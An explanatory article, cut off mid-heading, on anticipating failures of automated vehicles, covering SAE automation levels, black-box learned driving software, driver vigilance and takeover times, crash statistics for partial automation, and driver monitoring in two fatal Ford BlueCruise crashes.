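# Human factors and the black-box problem in anticipating failures of automated driving

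## What does it mean to anticipate how an automated vehicle will fail?

Automated driving uses hardware and software to do some or all of the work of driving a road vehicle. Simpler systems keep a car in its lane and at a distance from the traffic ahead while the driver watches. The most advanced carry passengers across a city with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, completed 1,528,823 such rides in California in September 2026, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

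Regulators who decide whether automated vehicles may use public roads would like to know how a vehicle will fail before it hurts anyone. One obstacle is the black-box problem. The software has learned to drive from data, so engineers can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot easily tell why one led to the other. The other obstacle is human factors, the ways people's attention, understanding, workload and habits affect a system they use or supervise. People who supervise an automated car behave differently once the car does most of the driving.

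### Who watches the road and who must act

The usual vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE International, an association of engineers. It sorts driving automation into six levels according to which parts of the driving are done by the human and which by the system.

| Level | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and responds | Acts when the automation reaches its limits | Where it works |
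|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system share | Driver | Driver | Stated conditions |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Stated conditions |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | A person, when the system asks | Stated conditions |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Stated conditions |
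| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Wherever a competent human could drive |

Driving technology counts as an automated driving system (ADS) only from Level 3 upwards, where it performs the whole driving task while it is on. Level 2 technology performs only part of that task, even if the ride feels smooth.

A hands-free motorway function is an everyday example of partial automation. In Engadget's *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system*, a reporter tried one in a Mercedes SUV near San Francisco. The car steered, kept its speed and changed lanes, while a camera tracked the driver's eyes to make sure they stayed on the road. Most of the drive was uneventful, but then the SUV failed to detect a car coming up fast in the left lane and tried to move into its path. The reporter had to grab the wheel, which is part of the driver's job at Level 2.

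Conditional automation (Level 3) looks similar from outside but gives the person much more freedom. Mercedes's Drive Pilot let its users watch videos or play games in a traffic jam, but not nap, according to Thubron's *Mercedes-Benz becomes first automaker to sell Level 3 autonomous vehicles*. They had to resume driving when the system prompted them, a step known as a takeover. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class in 2026. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* attributes this to lukewarm demand and high production costs, and reports that a faster successor is still in development. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, held an expert roundtable in January 2023 that led to its report *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025). Participants heard a safety argument for leaving Level 3 out of the law altogether. Someone who has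 stopped paying attention is unlikely to assess a hard situation better than the system that has just failed to handle it, so the handover may only move the risk onto the driver.

In a driverless taxi, the passenger has no part in the driving. Waymo's cars are the familiar example of Level 4. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted them in 14 cities in September 2026. If something breaks or conditions turn bad, the system itself has to bring the car to a safe stop, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder. A Level 5 system would do the same anywhere and in any weather. No system had reached Level 5 by early 2026, according to *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a reference page from the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

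A system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to work. Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, reports that Drive Pilot's American domain was limited to certain highway sections in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 miles per hour. Level 3 and 4 systems have to enforce such limits themselves and refuse to engage outside them, while at Level 2 the driver has to judge whether conditions are suitable. Domains also change. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, describes an expansion that took less than a week, and a forecast of failures on the old streets may not hold on the new ones.

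The manufacturer assigns a vehicle's automation level, which expresses what the manufacturer intends. SAE International states that no set of tests could conclusively verify the level. Under the standard, a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep still counts as the person ready to take over. A regulator can therefore learn from the level who is supposed to act, but needs empirical evidence to judge whether that person will.

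### How software learns to drive

Programmers can write rules for some parts of driving, such as stopping at a stop sign. City traffic involves too many situations for rules alone, so developers rely on machine learning, in which an algorithm finds patterns in data to meet a goal set by people, such as a low risk of collision.

A toy version shows what this involves. Suppose a program must choose how hard to brake from two numbers, the gap to the car ahead (in metres) and the closing speed (in metres per second):

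braking = (w₁ × gap) + (w₂ × closing speed)

The multipliers w₁ and w₂ are called weights. Suppose they start at −0.01 and 0.10. With a gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of 5 metres per second, the result is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, or 30 percent of full braking. A recording shows that a good human driver braked at 50 percent in the same situation. The training algorithm shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error, moves on to the next recording, and repeats this many times. The final values of the two weights make the car brake harder when it is closing fast, although nobody programmed that rule.

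Real driving networks work on the same principle at a much larger scale. Their inputs are camera pixels and other sensor readings, which pass through many layers of such sums, with millions of weights or more. An engineer can see from two weights that a higher closing speed means harder braking, but can learn almost nothing from a single weight among millions.

Besides having algorithms imitate human drivers, developers train them with images that people have labelled ("this patch is a cyclist") and with reinforcement, in which driving earns a score and the algorithm adjusts the weights to raise it. Some developers train separate networks for recognising objects and planning a path, while others train one end-to-end model for both. None of these methods supplies data for every situation a vehicle could meet. The International Transport Forum considers such a complete data set next to impossible,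 and gives the example of a system from the dry western United States that would need new checks before anyone trusted it in snow. In a scene unlike anything in its training, the network still produces whatever output its calculations happen to give.

### Foresight and hindsight

Anticipating a failure means specifying, before deployment, the kind of failure, the conditions that trigger it and roughly how often it will happen. "The lane-change function may struggle in heavy traffic" is too vague. A useful forecast, with invented figures, would be that when a car approaches in the next lane at least 50 km/h faster, the automated vehicle pulls out in front of it about once in 2,000 lane changes. A regulator could then ask for a better rear sensor or keep the function off certain roads. The near miss in the Mercedes shows the kind of failure and suggests the trigger, but gives no indication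 of how often it would happen.

Detecting a defect afterwards is a different activity from anticipating one, and it has its own institutions. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) separates the tests done before approval from later work, in which authorities retest vehicles already on the market, manufacturers report on how their systems perform in service, and investigators reconstruct crashes. The formal remedy for a safety defect is a recall, which for driving software is often an update. The evidence is better after a failure has happened, but by then someone may have been injured. The two activities inform each other, because regulators can learn from a crash in one fleet what to look for in the next.

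For this purpose, "failure" has to cover more than broken parts. SAE International reserves "system failure" for malfunctions and excludes the momentary lapses of a Level 1 or 2 feature that result from the limits of its design. That makes sense for a vocabulary in which the driver is there to catch such lapses, but a regulator has to include them, because an automated vehicle can behave dangerously while every component works as its makers intended. The International Transport Forum gives the example of a vehicle with no malfunction that turns into a bicycle lane.

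### Two kinds of test, and what falls between them

Governments have long treated drivers and machines as separate parts of road safety. To get a licence, a person usually has to show adequate eyesight and fitness, pass a test on the rules, and drive for a while beside an examiner. These requirements set a minimum but do not guarantee safe driving later. After that, the law relies on traffic enforcement and the driver's liability for the consequences.

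The machine goes through a different process, historically on test benches and tracks, where engineers measure properties such as tyre grip and braking. The United States uses self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet the safety standards. Europe uses type approval, in which an authority must approve a vehicle type against set requirements before the manufacturer can sell it. Britain has adopted a newer step called authorisation, in which the government decides that a particular vehicle may drive itself and a named company is answerable for it.

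The International Transport Forum concludes that neither vehicle tests nor human driving exams suit software that drives. A brake test shows that the car stops when the brake is pressed, but not whether the software will press it for a child in a dark coat. Examiners used to assess that kind of judgment in the human driver. One response is to give the software its own driving test. In the Forum's version, sensor checks correspond to the eye test, simulation and closed-track trials to the theory exam, and supervised driving in traffic to the practical exam.

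The parallel with a human driving test is useful up to a point. A short practical test works for people because an examiner can reasonably assume that someone who gives way to one cyclist will give way to another in different clothes and different light, but an examiner can't assume this of a trained network. Manufacturers might also tune their software to the scenarios they expect in the test, which is why the Forum wants scenarios varied and chosen at random. A software update or a new sensor can also change how the vehicle drives after it passes, and the approval then no longer describes its behavior.

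Partial automation opens a second gap, in how drivers are tested. The ordinary driving test covers steering, braking and reading traffic, but not whether a learner can watch a machine do those things for an hour and catch a rare mistake. The International Transport Forum notes that manufacturers have not had to show that driver-assistance functions can cope without human input, because a human is supervising. Vehicle approval therefore relies on a kind of attention that driver licensing does not test. New rules are arriving, including the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems, approved in June 2026 (China Daily, *Automated driving global code greenlit*, 2026).

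### A failure that needs both the software and the person

A hypothetical commuter drives the same motorway every morning with partial automation switched on. For four months the car has slowed for every queue, and she has started reading messages in slow traffic. One morning a maintenance lorry is stopped half in her lane with a low sun behind it. The network's training data held few scenes like this, and its output corresponds to a clear road, so the car keeps its speed. She would have had three seconds to brake if she had been watching the road, but she looks up with one second left.

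Her driving and the car's brakes would both have passed a test that week. Her mistake was overreliance, which means trusting automation beyond what it can do and so monitoring it too little. This mistake was fairly predictable. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf observe in *Considering human/machine interactions* that drivers who cannot see how a feature works form their own idea of it from a few encounters, and may overestimate what it can do. They add that crashes commonly blamed on human error may stem from a designer's wrong assumption about what people will do.

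The frequency of such a crash is a product of three terms:

crashes per trip = (how often the scene occurs) × (chance that the software misses it) × (chance that the driver fails to catch the miss)

Suppose a particular scene turns up once in 10,000 trips, the software misses it one time in 50, and drivers fail to catch one miss in 10. The result is one crash in 5 million trips. Engineers then halve the software's misses, to one in 100. If the better record leads drivers to relax, so that they fail to catch one miss in five, the crash rate stays the same despite the better software. These numbers are made up, but they show why a regulator cannot measure the car and the driver separately and multiply the results: how often drivers catch the software's misses depends on how often it makes them.

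The black-box problem affects the middle term, because nobody can list the scenes the network will misread by inspecting its weights. The last term depends on human factors, and its value can change gradually as people get used to the car. In a driverless taxi, the passenger is no longer part of the sum, but a similar term can return if staff assist the vehicle remotely.

Proposals for opening the black box use two easily confused terms, explainability and interpretability. Explainability is the ability to state, in terms people understand, the factors that produced a system's output. Interpretability is the degree to which a model's internal parts can be given meanings. For the lorry, an explanation might be that glare hid the outline, so the system planned for an empty lane. An interpretation would establish, say, that one group of values inside the network stands for "stationary vehicle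 ahead" and that those values stayed low. An engineer can get both directly from the toy braking formula. Both are hard to get from deep networks, which Fernández Llorca and colleagues attribute to the networks' size, structure and number of parameters. Publishing the code would not solve this, because, as the International Transport Forum points out, even an algorithm's designer may be unable to tell from it why the system did what it did.

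## Why do drivers fail to catch the automation's mistakes?

The commuter who looked up too late was doing a job that Bainbridge (1983) had called impossible decades before cars like hers were sold. *Ironies of Automation* discussed industrial plants and aircraft in which computers had taken over routine control. Designers automated what they could and left people mostly to watch the computer and step in when it failed. Bainbridge argued that people are bad at this, and that they get worse when the machine performs well for a long time. Drivers also have less time to work out what is happening than many plant operators, who might have had several minutes.

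### Watching for something that rarely happens

Vigilance is the ability to keep paying attention when almost nothing happens. Citing laboratory work from 1950, Bainbridge put its limit at about half an hour, even for highly motivated people. To hold operators' attention, plants made them keep a log, but people can write down readings without taking them in. Staging extra failures would give operators more to notice, but it would also make them stop trusting the system. Bainbridge concluded that plants needed automatic alarms to do the monitoring, but that leaves open who would notice if an alarm failed. In a Level 2 car, the dangerous mistake is often one the software has not detected, so no alarm sounds.

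The half-hour figure probably does not carry over exactly to a motorway, where the view keeps changing. But the driver is there to catch the car's mistakes, and those may come weeks apart.

Overreliance is a different problem. A driver whose vigilance is fading is still trying to watch, while an overreliant driver has concluded from experience that watching isn't worth the effort. The commuter's low estimate of the risk was correct nearly every morning. Researchers usually describe this problem with terms from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997), which distinguishes "misuse", or overreliance, from "disuse", in which people ignore automation that would have helped them, often because it has raised too many false alarms.

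Warnings may not prevent overreliance. Bloomfield and colleagues describe automation bias, in which people perform worse with a technical aid than they would without it. They cite a health care case study in which operators made such errors even though they stayed vigilant, followed the instructions and said they did not trust the technology.

Recent statements from American safety bodies are consistent with this. The Associated Press reported that Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, opened a March 2026 hearing on two fatal crashes involving Ford's hands-free system by saying that drivers using such systems are much more likely to focus on phones or infotainment screens. Jessica Jermakian of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, described the same pattern in Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually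 Work*. Some of these drivers may have switched the automation on because they wanted to use their phones, so the automation may not have caused all of the distraction, but regulators have to deal with inattentive drivers either way.

Tesla has published evidence for the opposite view in *Article 39*, a dashboard supporting the European approval of its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Despite its name, FSD is a Level 2 system. Tesla's engineers tracked where drivers looked before 28,307 lane changes. With FSD on, drivers made at least one relevant check before the car crossed the line about 92 percent of the time. Without it, they did so 91 percent of the time before moving left and 81 percent before moving right. These results are weaker evidence against overreliance than Tesla claims. The cars belonged to Tesla's engineering fleet, although the company says that drives with people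 who were not trained safety drivers gave consistent results. A glance at the car's own screen counted as a check. The results also describe lane changes, whereas vigilance fails during uneventful driving.

### Taking back a task someone else was doing

A driver who does notice the mistake still has to know what is going on around the car. Bainbridge observed that plant operators would arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who is steering and braking knows without trying that there is a van behind, that the left lane is free, and that the car is closing fast on the queue ahead. A driver who has been supervising may have to work all this out from scratch, and in an emergency will act on whatever part of it they know.

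Drivers can also be wrong about what the car is doing. This mode confusion arises easily because Levels 2 and 3 can feel identical from the driver's seat. Bloomfield and colleagues mention truck drivers who used a Level 2 function as though it were Level 3 and let their attention lapse. They also raise the case of someone who rents or borrows a car and, out of habit, leaves it a task that only their own car can do. In their catalogue of driver failures, French accident researchers have started to code not knowing the automation's status separately from expecting it to do things it cannot do (Chajmowicz, van Elslande and colleagues, 2024, *Human Drivers and Automated Vehicles Team Up*). A clearer display might fix the first error but not the second.

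Drivers can also lose skill, because physical skills fade without use. According to Bainbridge, the fine judgment of when and how hard to act suffers most. A formerly expert operator who has only been monitoring may be a novice again by the time the machine fails, and a failing machine takes more skill to control than one that is working normally. Drivers probably lose skill slowly. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, divided the miles that Tesla claimed for FSD by the number of American cars equipped for it and got about 2,200 miles per car, so the average owner still gets plenty of practice, though heavy users may not. Bainbridge also worried that early automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later recruits would lack. People who learn to drive in a car that does most of the driving would be in the same position as those recruits.

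### Habits that shift over months

These tendencies change gradually after a driver buys the car, a process researchers call behavioural adaptation. Tesla's mileage data show it across its fleet. Highways accounted for 73 percent of FSD miles in North America in the first quarter of 2024 but 62 percent in the last quarter of 2025, as drivers used the system more on city streets. Tesla credits a major software release for the shift and says drivers now disengage the system less often and rely on it more. It presents this as good news because collision rates off the highway fell over the same period. It may well be good news, but it also means that a year after approval, drivers no longer behave as they did when the regulator studied them.

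In March 2018, a Tesla using Autopilot, an older Level 2 system, was in a fatal crash in Mountain View, California. The car mistook worn road markings for the edge of its lane, steered into the wedge of road before a highway divider and accelerated. The driver, an experienced user of the system, had his hands off the wheel and did nothing in the seven seconds he had to react. Chajmowicz and colleagues attribute this to overtrust built up through routine use, together with a secondary task. The overtrust is an inference, since the driver died, but thousands of people were driving past the same markings every day without trouble.

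### How long a takeover takes

Seven seconds is plenty of time by the standards of takeover research. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator, often reading or playing a game, while the automation drives. Then the car signals the volunteer to take over, or a hazard appears. Takeover time runs from that moment until the volunteer first brakes, steers or presses a button.

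The experiments yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. In 2024, a Ford with the company's hands-free system hit a stationary car in Philadelphia at 72 mph, or about 32 metres a second. At that speed, a vehicle travels about 88 metres before the average participant does anything. Hard braking on a dry road, at an assumed 7 metres per second squared, takes roughly another 74 metres. To stop in time, the driver would need to start reacting about 160 metres before the obstacle.

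The average varies a lot with conditions. The table lists the differences Zhang and colleagues found within experiments, with distances calculated at 72 mph.

| Condition compared | Change in mean takeover time | Change in distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s | +43 m |
| Eyes closed beforehand, against staying alert* | +1.19 s | +38 m |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s | +9 m |
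| Second takeover, against the first | −1.00 s | −32 m |
| Car asks for a takeover, against no request | −0.58 s | −19 m |
| Request by sound, against a visual request alone* | −1.41 s | −45 m |

*Five or fewer experiments.

Drivers also took over more slowly when they had more time. The mean takeover time was 2.25 seconds in urgent scenarios and 3.95 seconds in relaxed ones. In one study with a 60-second countdown, participants waited almost 20 seconds on average, presumably because they had no reason to hurry. A short takeover time does not necessarily mean a safe takeover. Some of the fastest responses in the literature were violent swerves or hard braking, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure how well people drove after taking over.

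*Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time*, a later meta-analysis of 42 papers, sorts what drivers were doing before they took over by whether it occupied the eyes, ears, hands or mind. The distinction matters because in the 2019 data visual tasks and handheld devices slowed drivers down, while listening and mental effort had no clear effect. These experiments therefore support a rule against holding a phone more strongly than a rule against listening to podcasts.

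Most differences between the laboratory and a commute on a familiar road make laboratory takeover times too optimistic, although simulators feel safe, which may make people slower than they would be in real danger. In 92 of the 129 experiments the same people went through several conditions, and practice alone shortens takeover times by about a second. A real driver may face a first emergency after months without one. The car also asked the driver to take over in 486 of the 520 conditions, so little of this research covers silent errors, where the car gives no warning, which are the usual worry at Level 2.

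The average response time is the wrong measure for a regulator because it can hide the slowest drivers. Suppose 95 drivers in a group of 100 respond in 2.4 seconds and the other five take 9 seconds. The mean is 2.73 seconds, almost exactly the figure from the experiments. If the hazard leaves six seconds to respond, all five slow drivers crash, even though the mean is well under six seconds. Researchers have also usually left out participants who never responded, so the average excludes the worst failures, such as a driver falling asleep. Zhang and colleagues did find that conditions with longer averages also had a wider spread (a correlation of 0.82), so the mean gives some indication of how slow the slowest drivers are. They still warn against using their results to estimate crash risk or to set a safe amount of warning time, because crashes may come from a response as rare as one in 100,000.

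### Better software, same number of uncaught errors

When software improves, drivers can relax enough to cancel out the gain. This can happen when the software's misses halve, as with the commuter's lorry, and also when the improvement is much larger. For example, an invented system needs correcting once every 100 miles, so it makes 100 errors over 10,000 miles. Its drivers are used to intervening and catch 99 percent of them, so one gets through. Engineers then improve the software tenfold, so that it makes only 10 errors over the same distance. Drivers have relaxed and now catch 90 percent, so one still gets through. A regulator who examined only the software would have recorded a tenfold gain in safety, even though the number of uncaught errors had not changed. If drivers had caught only 80 percent, two errors would have got through, twice as many as before the improvement.

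Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year gets 120 reminders to pay attention from the first system and 12 from the second. The errors also become harder to spot. In discussing professional test drivers, Bloomfield and colleagues point out that easily spotted mistakes get reported and fixed, so the remaining ones tend to be those that people are bad at spotting. The catch rate could therefore fall even if drivers stay as alert as ever.

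A regulator therefore cannot predict safety from software quality alone. The percentages in the example are made up, so real catch rates may not fall this fast. If they do, crash records should show little benefit from partial automation.

### Do cars with partial automation crash less?

IIHS (2024) reported on a comparison by its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, of insurance claims for damage to other people's vehicles. The comparison covered Nissan and BMW models that had been on the road for years. Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8 percent fewer such claims, and adding adaptive cruise control or Nissan's partial automation did not reduce claims further. For BMWs and Minis, the reduction was 13 percent with warning and braking, and 25 percent when adaptive cruise control was added. Partial automation added no statistically significant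 reduction.

Claims records, though, do not show whether the automation was on or what kind of road the car was using, so thousands of low-speed collisions could obscure a real benefit on motorways. Jessica Cicchino, a researcher at IIHS, looked for this benefit in police reports from 17 states, counting only the crash types that partial automation could plausibly prevent. Her initial comparison seemed to show it. Rogues with warning and braking had 49 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with neither, and those with partial automation had 62 percent fewer.

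But the advantage was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to switch the system on and its lane-centring often does not work. The advantage was largest in the dark, and Cicchino found from Nissan's marketing material that Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have good headlights. At least part of the apparent benefit probably came from the headlights, or from the kind of person who buys the better trim. Among the BMWs, partial automation had no significant effect on lane-departure crashes, the only type she could compare fairly.

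These studies found no clear benefit, but that does not show that the systems cause harm. Drivers' poorer monitoring may have offset the benefit of better steering, as in the invented example, or drivers may have used the systems too rarely to affect the totals. Neither data set can distinguish between these explanations. The cars date from 2013 to 2019, so newer systems could do better.

By contrast, automatic braking combined with a warning cuts rear-end crashes in half, according to IIHS's *Advanced driver assistance*. Mazda's *New Study Shows Strong, Compounding Safety Benefits* (2026) describes a claims study of 2015–2023 Mazdas in which property damage claims fell by 13 percent with the basic set of crash-avoidance features and by 39 percent with the fullest. These emergency features mostly intervene only when a collision is close, so they give the driver much less reason to stop watching.

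In 2024, IIHS president David Harkey compared partial automation to power windows, a convenience with no safety value. He sounded more positive in WTOP News' *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026), saying that such systems can have a safety benefit, though he still worried about distraction. His colleague Jermakian told Motor1 the same year that the Institute's data showed no safety benefit.

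### The case for supervised automation

Automation can make driving safer even if the driver pays less attention, as long as the software errors that the driver misses are rarer than the mistakes the driver would have made alone. For example, missing one software error every 10,000 miles is an improvement for a driver who would otherwise make an equally dangerous mistake every 5,000 miles. Software also does not get tired, and it may make driving less tiring. Tesla counted 0.44 signs of driver fatigue per 1,000 highway miles with FSD, compared with 1.34 in manual driving.

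Tesla has by far the most data on the question. The rates below come from the same dashboard and cover North America from January to October 2025. A major collision is one that sets off an airbag or similar restraint. Tesla attributes it to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before the collision.

| Road type | FSD: major collisions per million miles | Manual driving, Tesla with active safety features |
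|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Arterial road | 0.144 | 0.459 |
| Urban collector road | 0.383 | 0.760 |
| Local access road | 0.597 | 0.999 |

These differences are large and rest on 382 major collisions with FSD, so chance is not a good explanation, though selection might be. Over all roads, manual driving had about 2.5 times as many major collisions per mile as FSD. But FSD users do more of their driving on highways, where crashes are rarer for everybody. Reweighting the FSD rates to the manual drivers' mix of roads lowers the ratio to about 1.9. Tesla acknowledges that it could not also correct for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that its figures are not causal estimates.

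Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks most of the uncorrected differences make FSD look safer than it is. For example, the system reportedly switches off in sun glare, leaving those dangerous miles to the human. Federal crash reporting looks back 30 seconds before a crash, not five. The most violent crashes can also destroy the equipment that would have reported them. But members of the National Transportation Safety Board suspect that some drunk or drugged drivers use driver assistance because they believe it will help them get home, and such trips would make a system look worse than it is.

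Tesla's safety page in 2026 claimed one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD, against one per 660,000 for the average American driver, an eightfold difference, Electrek reported. Reuters had 11 traffic-safety researchers review the method for *Tesla's AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech*. Tesla had counted its own crashes only if an airbag went off, but had counted other people's whenever a vehicle needed towing. That mismatch alone inflated the claim about threefold. The comparison also set fairly new Teslas against an American fleet that is much older on average and often lacks modern safety features. Tesla says the towing data was the closest federal match it could find, and that the most valid comparison is the one within its own fleet. Its critics agree on the second point. Koopman used figures from November 2025 to compare FSD with manual driving in Teslas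 that have active safety features, and found a 1.8-fold advantage where Tesla had claimed nearly sixfold.

Tesla's estimates also vary by region. Its first year of data from Australia and New Zealand showed 40 percent fewer collisions per kilometre, according to techAU's *Driving with FSD enabled is definitively safer*. Its first four months of data from the European Union showed 5.2 times fewer, zecar reported, but covered only 65 million kilometres of FSD and manual driving combined, a short distance for counting collisions. Tesla says it spent months validating the North American data with the Dutch vehicle authority. Outsiders cannot repeat that validation because European regulators, under pressure from Tesla, have kept FSD safety data secret, according to Kirkham and Mannes (2026) in *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret*. In the United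 States, two senators have asked the federal safety regulator to examine Tesla's published statistics, according to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026).

It seems fairly likely, then, that some drivers are safer with FSD than without it. The figures do not establish this for drivers in general, and they do not cover other manufacturers' systems. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. That is good evidence that software can drive more safely than people, but it does not fill these gaps, because no driver has to catch the software's mistakes in those cars.

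In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade announced that it would roughly halve its per-mile rate for miles driven with FSD on. In remarks quoted in IBTimes UK's *Tesla Drivers Get 50% Insurance Cut*, its president, Shai Wininger, said the discount reflects the improvement in a driver who uses the technology, not the technology driving by itself. Lemonade has promised further cuts as the software gets safer, but by the arithmetic above, it will also have to monitor the drivers.

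## Can driver monitoring make human attention predictable?

Many cars already have a driver monitoring system, which uses sensors and software to judge whether the driver is attentive and issue warnings. A good enough system would keep drivers catching the driving software's mistakes even as they came to trust the car. Two fatal crashes in 2024 show how a monitor can work as designed and still fail to stop inattentive driving.

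### From a camera image to an alarm

Both crashes involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E running BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States and recommends remedies. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how Ford's monitoring works:

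1. A camera on top of the steering column films the driver's face.
2. Software estimates the position of the head and the direction of the eyes, which together give a line of sight. The error can reach 4.1 degrees, or about 2.6 inches at the bottom of the windscreen.
3. The software assigns the line of sight to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instruments, the central screen, a side window or the footwell. Only the windscreen counts as attentive.
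4. A timer runs while the driver's gaze stays outside the windscreen zone. After five seconds, the system classes the driver as distracted.
5. A warning appears among the instruments, together with a chime. (If the driver is already looking at the instruments, the chime comes three seconds later.) If the driver still does not look up, the sound becomes continuous and the car adds an alert that the driver can feel. Finally the car brakes, either to about 6 mph or to a stop.

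At 72 mph a car covers about 160 metres in the five seconds before the first alert, roughly the distance in which the average participant in the takeover experiments could have reacted and stopped.

Many earlier Level 2 systems monitored drivers only with a torque sensor, which measures the turning force the driver's hands apply to the steering wheel. BlueCruise also uses one in its hands-on mode and gives a first warning after 15 seconds without any input. Torque is weak evidence of attention, because a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone, and a weight attached to the wheel can produce a similar signal. The sensor also detects little torque from drivers who don't try to fool it. On the trip that ended in an earlier Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and detected torque for a total of 25 seconds. Unlike a torque sensor, a camera measures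 where the driver is looking.

Ford's camera system detects distraction but not drowsiness or drunkenness. The car's separate drowsiness feature relies on detecting irregular steering, so it is useful only while a human is steering.

### San Antonio

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving back to Houston, Texas, on Interstate 10, following directions to a charging station. His Ford was in BlueCruise's hands-free mode and travelling at about 75 mph, slightly over the limit. A Honda CR-V had stopped in his lane. Its driver had roughly four times the blood alcohol at which Texas presumes impairment, though the NTSB could not establish why he had stopped. The road was straight and lit, the Honda was in view for about 12 seconds, and a driver further ahead had already steered around it. Neither the Ford's driver nor the system braked or steered, and the Ford hit the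 Honda at 74.7 mph, killing the Honda's driver.

The Ford had alerted its driver twice for looking away, 29 and 8 seconds before the impact. In the last five seconds, he looked at the road for a total of one second. He looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and back at the road after each, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The system logged him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, and gave no further alert. He later told Ford's staff that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

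The alert at eight seconds gives reason to doubt that better warnings will solve the problem. By then the Honda was in plain view, and eight seconds is about three times the average takeover time in the experiments. The warning came early enough, but it did not bring his attention back to the road for long enough to matter.

Ford had predicted the software's part in the failure. Above 65 mph, its adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. At long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking unnecessarily endangers the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking has no such cut-off, but Ford told the NTSB that it did not expect current radar and camera systems to detect a stationary car with enough confidence to brake for it at high speed in the dark. The owner's manual did not mention the cruise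 control's limit. Safety in this situation therefore depended almost entirely on the driver.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because he was distracted, probably by the navigation display, and attributed this to overreliance on BlueCruise. It also cited the Honda's position in the lane and the system's failure to detect the Honda. Overreliance is an inference, since the driver declined to be interviewed and people also stare at navigation screens in cars they are driving themselves. But he had driven the car more than 11,000 miles and seemed to understand the system, so ignorance of what it could do is a less likely explanation.

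### Philadelphia

Eight days later, at 3:16 in the morning, a 23-year-old woman was using hands-free BlueCruise on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, driving about 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The car ahead of the Ford swerved around them and lost control. Again, neither the driver nor the system braked or steered, and the Ford hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing in the road, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of his car.

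This Ford stored more data than the one in San Antonio, whose main BlueCruise module recorded nothing about the crash. The sensors first registered the stationary Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, when it was 49 feet away. The system's confidence in the detection was 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and emergency braking requires a 5. The system issued a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but it may not have reached the driver.

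The driver had received one alert for looking away, 26 seconds before the crash. For the final five seconds, the log records her gaze as continuously on the windscreen and lists her as attentive with high confidence. The camera saved one picture, taken two seconds before impact. It shows her facing forward with her eyes open, holding a dark, rectangular object in her left hand at the top of the steering wheel.

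The object was probably a phone. Phone records show no call or text at that moment, and investigators never got access to the phone, so what she was doing with it is unknown. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, above the legal limit of 0.08, and cannabis may have impaired her further. The swerving car may also have hidden the Elantra until late. Even with a clear view, she would have had only about five seconds to react at her speed, compared with nearly eight at the speed limit.

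In its probable cause, the NTSB cited alcohol, distraction, probably by the phone, and again overreliance on the automation. It listed the driver's speed and Ford's decision not to tie BlueCruise more closely to the car's speed-limit function as contributing factors. With so many causes, it is impossible to say whether a better monitor would have prevented this crash. An alert about the phone might not have been enough for a driver that drunk.

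### Why both drivers counted as attentive

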